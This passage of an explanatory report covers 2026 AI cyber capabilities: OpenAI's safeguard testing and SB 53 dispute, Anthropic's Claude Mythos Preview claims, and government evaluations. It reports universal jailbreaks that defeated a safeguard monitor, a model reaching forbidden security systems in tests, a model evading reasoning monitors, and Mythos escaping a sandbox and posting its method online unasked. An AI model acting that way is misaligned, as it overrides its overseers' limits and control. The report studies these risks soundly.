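OpenAI also paid for 3,526 hours of attacks on this monitor. In one part of the exercise, testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that repeatedly defeat the safeguards. They found six that worked on all the sample requests and 14 that worked on most of them. AISI developed another in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, AISI's method obtained prohibited answers to 78% of the requests in a test set.

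OpenAI did not consider these results a reason to delay the launch. It argued that jailbreaks took effort to find, that it might still detect and ban people who used them, and that it could fix the weaknesses as it learned of them. This argument is reasonable for attackers who need the model's help over weeks, since each session is another chance to detect them, but weaker for those who need only a single exploit. OpenAI also acknowledged that an attacker might split a large operation into small requests that each look harmless.

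The trusted access programme began on the day of the release. It gave companies and individuals who verified their identity more freedom to do high-risk work, including authorised break-in tests, analysis of malicious software and research on cryptography. Members still could not attack systems without the owner's permission, and OpenAI could expel those who kept trying. The company also offered $10 million in API credits for defensive projects.

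### The Midas Project's complaint

Five days after the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the allegation and the company's reply.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires for a High model. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, which required the extra safeguards only for models that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

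The system card partly supports the complaint. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it checked actions only after they had happened. The company conceded that this would not adequately control the risks of internal use. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether the framework required more.

OpenAI admitted that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High model needed the safeguards. It explained its intended meaning in a note in the system card and promised to make it explicit in later versions of the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. OpenAI could have done so, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework.

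OpenAI's reading also depends on evidence that the model lacked autonomy. The company had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitute measures and its staff's judgement. Elsewhere in the same system card, it described the cyber range results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Improvement doesn't mean that the model had reached a dangerous level, but OpenAI applied different standards of proof to hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that level out, but set aside the autonomy condition because it had not seen enough evidence of autonomy.

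Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to do so. It warned that such gains weaken arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable of sabotage. It also found that the model rarely deceived on its own initiative, but Apollo's tests were short and did not measure whether sabotage would go unnoticed.

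Violations of SB 53 can lead to fines in the millions of dollars. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked. OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance.

### Separate versions for vetted users

In April 2026, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests, through its trusted access programme. It made GPT-5.5 generally available the same month. In August, OpenAI confirmed that it had not rated any model before Astra as Critical.

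Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public that month, while OpenAI sold its general model and restricted only the more permissive version. The two companies faced somewhat different risks, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's longest puzzles but was far behind it at developing exploits on ExploitBench.

Under OpenAI's approach, ordinary customers benefit from a model's general skills, and defenders can ask for access to more of its abilities. But the public version may still have much of the restricted version's ability, so safety depends on its refusals and monitoring. If a model stays private, a jailbreak is useful only to someone who already has access.

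OpenAI later divided restricted access into levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and exploit development, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI has rated several models Critical since September 2026, and most of them are on general sale.

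| Model | Release in 2026 | Cyber rating | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | Treated as High | Paying ChatGPT users, with full API access delayed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July | Treated as High | The public, after a limited release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Critical | Selected organisations, then paying users |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Critical | Selected Daybreak Red customers |
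| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | Critical | Paying users and API customers |

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still placed all three GPT-5.6 models at High. Sol and Terra could find flaws and produce parts of exploits, but OpenAI did not see them complete an attack on a hardened target by themselves.

GPT-6 Astra did complete such attacks in the browser and operating-system experiments that led to its Critical rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on several shorter tests. In one, the models attacked software similar to what OpenAI uses to isolate its own AI agents. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and Sol broke one, and nearly all the flaws they used were zero-days. In another, the models had to work out how programs functioned without seeing the source code. The programs were privately written, so the models could not have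 memorised the answers. Astra fully solved 99.2% of these tasks in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

These tests are better evidence than Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it but still received full credit for exploiting a different published flaw that it recalled.

Irregular's tests also show how much the models had improved since February. Astra solved nine of ten multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Astra's success rate at evading defences was 52%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the challenges were comparable, the models had become much better at breaking in but not at avoiding detection.

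OpenAI decided that Astra needed safeguards even for internal use, citing both its hacking skills and its ability to act autonomously. This fits the reading of the framework that OpenAI had defended against the Midas Project, which set both as conditions, and Astra now met both. OpenAI tightened controls on training and testing after the Hugging Face break-in, and added further protections once it suspected that Astra might be Critical. It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all the model's tool use and alerted staff who could stop it.

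OpenAI also built a test based on the break-in. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks and put tempting security systems within reach that they were not supposed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI later added to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

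The public version of Astra can check code for security problems but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Some of the published hacking scores therefore don't reflect what an ordinary customer can do with it. For example, OpenAI used Daybreak Blue access when it measured Astra's results on recent browser flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a more permissive version of the same name on 5 November. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. International Business Times Australia reported that OpenAI's researchers used the new model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. They also used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. A Firefox engineer said the model found them even after several earlier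 AI models had helped to harden the browser, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

The same results could be used to advertise a model to defenders or to warn about attackers. Dragos, an industrial security company, tested one of OpenAI's more permissive models on a mock power plant with very little instruction. The model found two zero-days in the software engineers use to manage the plant's protective equipment. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest.

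OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity, according to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The same rating had led OpenAI to pause some work on Astra in August. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI intends Sol for everyday use and charges API customers a quarter of Astra's price for it.

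The safeguards had not improved in every respect. After OpenAI found that both models resisted jailbreaks less well, it changed the point at which they refuse risky requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that such monitoring will remain useful where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

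## Claude Mythos Preview: the leaked draft, the April 2026 announcement and its evidence

The public first learned of Claude Mythos Preview on 26 March 2026, when Fortune reported on a draft launch post that Anthropic had accidentally left publicly accessible. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, published test results, and said it would not release the model to the public.

### The leaked draft

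Anthropic keeps the text and images for its blog in a content management system, which made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it as private. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that anyone with some technical knowledge could request unpublished files without logging in. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the material for Fortune and found close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were discarded images and logos, but one was the draft about the new model. Anthropic closed off access after Fortune alerted it. It blamed "human error" and said its AI tools were not involved.

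The draft had two versions, which differed only in whether they called the model Mythos or Capybara, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). In both, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

The best-known phrase from the leak, "unprecedented cybersecurity risks", may not be Anthropic's wording. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, used it without quotation marks to summarise the company's view. Davies, in *What is Anthropic's Mythos?*, then quoted it as coming from the draft. The passages Nolan quoted are more tentative about risk. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to understand the model's "potential near-term risks in the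 realm of cybersecurity" and share what it learned with defenders.

Anthropic confirmed much less than the draft contained. A spokesperson said the company was testing a general-purpose model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity", and called it "a step change" and Anthropic's most capable model so far. The spokesperson did not repeat the comparison with other companies' models or the prediction about defenders. Cybersecurity stocks fell even though the public had no test results, only the draft's striking claim and a vaguer official one. Davies also cites an Axios report that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely.

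The draft also gave cost as a reason for a slow release. The model was "very expensive for us to serve", and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. At that stage, the company planned to start with a few customers and gradually widen access through its API. By April it had decided against general release, and its launch post gave only security as the reason.

### The announcement and the terms of access

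Anthropic's launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

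Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving defenders a head start. Its 11 launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware suppliers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Members could use it to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, and to carry out authorised penetration tests.

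Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic relied more on choosing trustworthy users than on restricting what they could ask. It monitored conversations for three kinds of use: prohibited work such as developing computer worms, high-risk dual-use work such as writing exploits, and ordinary dual-use work such as looking for flaws. It did not block any of them, because defenders might need the answers. It planned to block prohibited requests and most high-risk ones in future models for the general public.

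This arrangement depends on keeping everyone else from using the model, but Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that unauthorised users had gained access. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) criticised Anthropic for deciding unilaterally which parts of the world's critical infrastructure would get protection first. The partners also signed confidentiality agreements, which limited what they could tell others about their findings. According to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, Anthropic said that partners had asked for these agreements and that it later relaxed them so that key information could spread.

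### Puzzles and known flaws

Anthropic published its evidence in the system card, which contains the more standardised tests, and in a technical post by its security researchers, which describes the search for new flaws.

The first test in the system card is Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles. Anthropic ran 35 of them ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved all 35 every time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the test is no longer informative.

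On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 0.83. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, scored 0.67, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65. Each model had one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, so Mythos Preview solved roughly 240 more than Opus 4.6 and failed about half as often.

Anthropic used this CyberGym comparison in its launch post to illustrate the "substantial difference" between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The comparison is solid evidence of improvement, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would sell Opus 4.6 to anyone and withhold Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 could already reproduce two thirds of the flaws, and CyberGym doesn't test exploitation.

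### The crash ladder

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an internal test that comes closer to an attack. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, where the software takes in data. It grades the worst crash from each attempt on five tiers. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and at tier 5 the model controls which instructions the program runs next, which is usually a late stage in building an exploit.

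Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Neither went further. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

The model caused at least twice as many simple crashes as its predecessors, and it reached the top of the ladder on ten targets, where they had never reached it. All ten had the latest patches installed, so the model was not just exploiting flaws that the projects had already fixed. It made 7,000 attempts, so only one in 700 succeeded. A single attempt to break into a particular program would usually have failed, but an attacker who didn't mind which program it was would have had ten to choose from. Anthropic doesn't name the ten, so outsiders can't judge how widely people use them.

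### The Firefox exploits

The most widely repeated result comes from a test on Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, and after Mozilla fixed them, Anthropic tested whether models could write exploits for them in Firefox 147, which still had the flaws.

Anthropic gave the model crashes from 50 categories, all found by Opus 4.6, and ran five trials per category, 250 in total. Each trial used one category as a starting point. For full marks, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which JavaScript alone cannot do. It got half marks for a crash it could partly control.

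Carlini and colleagues report 181 working exploits and 29 partial successes for Mythos Preview. The system card shows the results in a chart. *Firefox 147*, an online guide to the test, lists the chart's values as 72.4% of trials for full success and 84.0% for at least partial success. The figures agree exactly, since 181 is 72.4% of 250 and 210 (181 plus 29) is 84.0%. The same calculation gives counts for the other two models.

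| Model | Full exploit | Partial control | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 29 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 36 | 212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 239 |

Opus 4.6 gained some control in 38 trials but completed the exploit in only two of them. Mythos Preview gained some control in 210 trials and completed the exploit in 181. Comparing these proportions gives clearer support than the 181 completions alone for Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview's main advance was in completing exploits.

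Anthropic left out the browser's sandbox and other protections in the test that produced the 72.4%. The model attacked a test program that imitated the part of Firefox that handles a web page. In the real browser, an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to get out of the sandbox, so the test produced no complete attacks on Firefox users. Carlini and colleagues mention the missing sandbox in a footnote.

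Only the system card reports that almost every successful run used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview kept returning to them even when Anthropic had told it to start from a different kind of crash. The 181 exploits therefore mostly repeat attacks on two flaws, and they do not show that the model could exploit 72% of the flaws it was given. When Anthropic removed the two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably.

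Mythos Preview's consistency is still worrying. An attacker needs only one good flaw, and picking the most promising out of 50 kinds of crash is a large part of an exploit writer's work. The result shows that the model could do this repeatedly without help. But it is weak evidence about how often the model would succeed with a randomly chosen flaw, because the model exploited so few distinct flaws in the sample. The scores also depend on which flaws are in the set. Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two easiest targets, which Anthropic attributes to Sonnet having spent its trials on flaws it could recognise as promising but couldn't exploit.

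Most retellings left out these qualifications. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, for example, reported that the model could turn a Firefox bug into a way "to accomplish something really bad" 72% of the time.

### The search for new flaws

Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions when it exploited old flaws in Linux. To rule out memorised answers, they put more weight on flaws nobody had reported before.

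Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They first had the model rank the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. They then assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the highest-ranked, so that the copies would not find the same flaw hundreds of times. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

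The search that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 searches at $20,000 each.

Mythos Preview also found several flaws in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, including one that was 16 years old. The search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing the 16-year-old flaw five million times without detecting it.

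Both flaws show that the model could find bugs that decades of checking had missed, but they are weaker evidence that it is dangerous. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, which can be costly, but not gain access to it. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

In the launch post's third and more serious example, Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. Anthropic had nearly a dozen examples of this kind, all of which require the attacker to already have an account. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's several layers of protection prevented it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans.

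The strongest case that Anthropic could describe in detail is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. With no human help after the first request, the model found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet full control of servers running a common file-sharing service. The flaw was unusually easy to exploit because several standard protections did not cover that part of the code. An outside company had also shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit it with human guidance, so the new model's advantage in this case was that it needed no guidance.

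Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux. The model classified 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The two exploits that Anthropic published need a special permission that most well-protected machines disable.

Anthropic's most alarming claims had the least public evidence. Carlini and colleagues report that the model exploited every major browser, and that in one case a web page could give an attacker access to the core of the visitor's operating system. Unlike the attacks in the Firefox test, this one got past the sandbox, but the researchers helped the model turn an initial exploit into the full attack. They published no details because the browsers were still unpatched.

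### What "thousands" rested on

The launch post states without qualification that Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity flaws. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, by flyingpenguin, points out that the system card contains no count of zero-days. Carlini and colleagues give the basis for the number in the technical post, where they state it more carefully.

Anthropic had hired security contractors to check the model's reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. By 7 April, the contractors had reviewed 198 reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if the remaining reports were equally accurate, Anthropic would have found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

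The main weakness of the 89% figure is how Anthropic selected the 198 reports. It sent the most severe ones to the contractors first, and these may be clearer or better documented than the rest. Some critics, including Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, criticized the small number of reviews, but a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about four or five percentage points.

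The extrapolation makes three other assumptions. It treats the reports as separate flaws, although different copies of the model may have reported the same one. It assumes that the contractors would have reached the same ratings if the model had not suggested them. And it applies one overall rate of agreement to every level of severity, although the model could rate high-severity flaws accurately and still overrate others as critical.

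Anthropic has since published enough data to check some of this. In its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), it reported 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. By 2 November, the total on the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports had risen to 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real. These later figures include the work of other Claude models, and the confirmed flaws include some that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix.

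The firms also mostly agreed with the model on severity. Of 1,868 flaws rated by both the model and a firm, 88.0% received the same rating from each. If high and critical are treated as one level, the firms confirmed 96% of the model's ratings. The critical ratings alone were much less reliable, with the firms confirming 170 of 302, or 56%. They rated most of the others high, and 14 of them low.

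"Thousands of high-severity flaws" was therefore a reasonable estimate. "Over a thousand" critical flaws was probably too high, since at the later rate the firms would confirm only about 560 of every thousand. Anthropic also found that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates, so the November update lowered several of its totals.

The other famous figure, that over 99% of the flaws were unpatched, reflects Anthropic's own backlog at least as much as the maintainers'. Anthropic counted everything the model had found, but its contractors had reviewed only 198 reports, and it had not yet told maintainers about most of the flaws.

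### Hashes as a promise to show the evidence later

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify. To partly address this, they published 15 hashes. A hash is a short string of letters and digits that a computer can easily calculate from a document, and changing even one comma in the document produces a completely different string. Nobody can practically work out the text from the string, or write a second document that produces the same one.

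Anthropic could therefore publish the hash of a secret report in April without revealing its contents. When it publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash. If the two match, Anthropic must have had exactly that document in April. The method does not show that the document is correct, and the researchers note that the files could be empty.

The 15 hashes cover reports and exploits for browsers, operating systems, cryptography software, a phone's lock screen and a virtual machine monitor, which isolates customers who share a cloud computer. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document itself once disclosure was complete, no later than 135 days after telling the maintainers about the flaw. For flaws reported by launch day, that deadline had passed by 20 August.

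On 17 July the post still showed all 15 hashes. Anthropic was within its deadline, although at least one of the flaws, in a cryptography library, had been public since the day of the launch.

Anthropic has since set up a much larger ledger on its dashboard, with 7,349 hashes on 2 November. The dashboard linked public advisories to only about 98 of the flaws in the ledger, or 1.3%. One is the FreeBSD flaw. Another, in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines for cloud services, seems to fit the unnamed flaw in the April post. But the ledger uses a different version of the hash function, so readers can't match its entries directly with the hashes from April.

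The newer entries are more useful as evidence. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a standard set of details, including the software, the location of the flaw, how to reproduce it and how severe the model thought it was. Once Anthropic reveals an entry, outsiders can check whether the model exaggerated, and Anthropic can't quietly improve the original rating. The dates warrant more caution because Anthropic takes them from its own records, and some are earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. A hash proves only that Anthropic had the document by the day the hash was published.

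Most entries will stay secret until maintainers catch up. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by November and knew of patches for 629.

### "Severe" fallout and "low" catastrophic risk

Anthropic published the launch post and the system card on the same day, and their descriptions of the danger seem to conflict. Anthropic warned of severe consequences for national security in the launch post but concluded in the system card that "catastrophic risks remain low".

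The two statements are about different things. The system card's conclusion covers the four risks that Anthropic assesses under its Responsible Scaling Policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and the automation of research. Hacking is not among them. The policy also uses "catastrophic" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to humanity's existence or the collapse of global order. A wave of attacks on hospitals and banks could be severe without being catastrophic in this sense. A reader who saw only the word "low" would still misunderstand Anthropic's view of cyberattacks.

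In the system card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, meaning the one that most reliably followed its developer's intentions, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk so far. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people give it more freedom because they trust it. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in one test, the model broke out of a restricted environment and then, without being asked, posted details of its method online.

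The card's section on hacking is more measured than the launch post. Anthropic concluded from outside tests that the model could attack small company networks by itself if they had weak security and no active defenders. The model failed in a simulated industrial network, and it found no new way out of a sandbox that the testers had patched and configured properly.

Anthropic says in the system card that it withheld Mythos Preview "largely" because of the model's hacking skills. A footnote adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", which is consistent with the policy having no threshold for hacking.

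The only condition Anthropic gave in the launch post for releasing such a model was better safeguards. It planned to test these on a future Opus model that posed less risk, and hoped eventually to offer Mythos-class models to everyone.

The policy did require some disclosure, and one critic believes Anthropic was late. Anthropic made an early version of the model available to its staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour check of its behaviour. According to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, the rules then in force seemed to require the company to explain within 30 days how some internally used models changed its assessment of risk. For Mythos Preview, the deadline would have been 26 March, the day of the leak. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April. The critic also argues that giving the model to selected customers may have triggered the duty earlier.

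### The exploit measurements of May 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough for the model. Outside researchers released two within weeks, and Cheng and colleagues published the model's results on 22 May. Anthropic still had to run the model for these tests, but the researchers who designed them had chosen the flaws and the rules.

Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench to run its own code, counting both versions of the test. In one version the model worked without interruption, and in the other it received prompts to finish when it was running out of turns or to keep going when it was about to give up early. Cheng and colleagues explain that the test software sent these prompts automatically, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes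 them as occasional human hints. With the prompts, Mythos Preview's average score rose only slightly, from 9.55 to 9.90 out of 16, while GPT-5.5's rose from 4.30 to 5.51.

One of the exploits impressed Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test. It worked almost always, while published attacks on the same flaw worked only some of the time. That reliability matters because an attacker may get only one try. Lee had once discussed the same approach with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. No public description of the technique existed for the model to copy.

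Mythos Preview also outperformed Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, which covers a wider range of software. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. This tenfold difference is much larger than the gap on CyberGym but much smaller than the 181 to 2 in the Firefox test, where nearly every trial depended on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still failed on more than four fifths of the ExploitGym tasks.

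The third test, Anthropic's own SCONE-bench, uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues selected 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed since January 2026, so each attack was known to work in practice. The training data of all the models ended before then, which makes memorised answers unlikely. The models had eight attempts at each contract, in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only one to exploit all 12, and would have stolen $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. The sum depends heavily on how much money a few contracts held, so the number of contracts exploited is a better measure of skill.

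Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available in six to twelve months, between November 2026 and May 2027. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September, but the public version refuses to write exploits.

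## What government testers found

Few outsiders could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, because few had access to the model. AISI had access and published its own results in April 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models from several countries. Neither body sells AI, and each gives the same tests to competing companies' models, so their figures are better for comparing developers than a launch post is.

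### AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag puzzles into four levels of difficulty. Puzzles at the top level, expert, normally require at least ten years' experience, and no model could solve one before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them in 73% of attempts, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. That figure probably comes from a small number of puzzles, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 with only eight at expert level.

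Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps, and never finished. These figures put the average for Mythos Preview's seven failed runs at about 18 steps, only slightly above Opus 4.6's average, so its lead came mainly from the three runs it finished.

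AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens per attempt, so AISI would have missed the result with a limit much lower than 100 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven earlier models, found that each tenfold increase in tokens brought a similar amount of further progress, with no sign of levelling off.

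On AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, the model has to attack an industrial control system in seven steps. Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the office computers on the way, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Cooling Tower was as undefended as The Last Ones, and on both ranges AISI gave the model network access and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had given it network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

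### What ten attempts can show

In May, AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had also given to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

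Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so going from three successes to six may not mean that the rate doubled. Three or more successes in ten would happen less than one time in 40 if the true rate were below about 7%, and three or fewer would be just as rare if it were above 65%. Three successes are therefore compatible with any rate between about 7% and 65%. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other results on The Last Ones.

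| Model | Completed attempts | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Both versions of Mythos Preview could have had the same 45% chance of success on each attempt. If so, chance alone would split their nine successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but that result also rests on only three completed runs.

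The tests show that both versions can complete the whole attack, and that both probably succeed more often than once in a hundred attempts. Even at a 7% success rate per attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 30%, the chance would be 97%. On a monitored network, however, each failed attempt also gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

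Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos, and it matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. AISI uses its figures for how long each puzzle would take a human expert to estimate the longest puzzles a model can solve 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so it would solve 80% of puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

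In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Over two years, it would grow 8-fold and about 34-fold, respectively.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on general software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

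Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but AISI could not tell by how much, because its puzzles were too easy for them. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few experts on those. AISI did not conclude whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's later work on computing budgets suggests that the published doubling times are too long. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per puzzle increased the estimated horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the trend behind the 4.7-month estimate steepened by the same proportion, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months, equivalent to roughly 17-fold growth a year. This figure is only illustrative,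 because AISI gave no doubling time at the higher limit and fitted the two trends to different sets of models. The 14-hour horizon is also partly extrapolated, since it is longer than any puzzle in the suite that AISI described in May.

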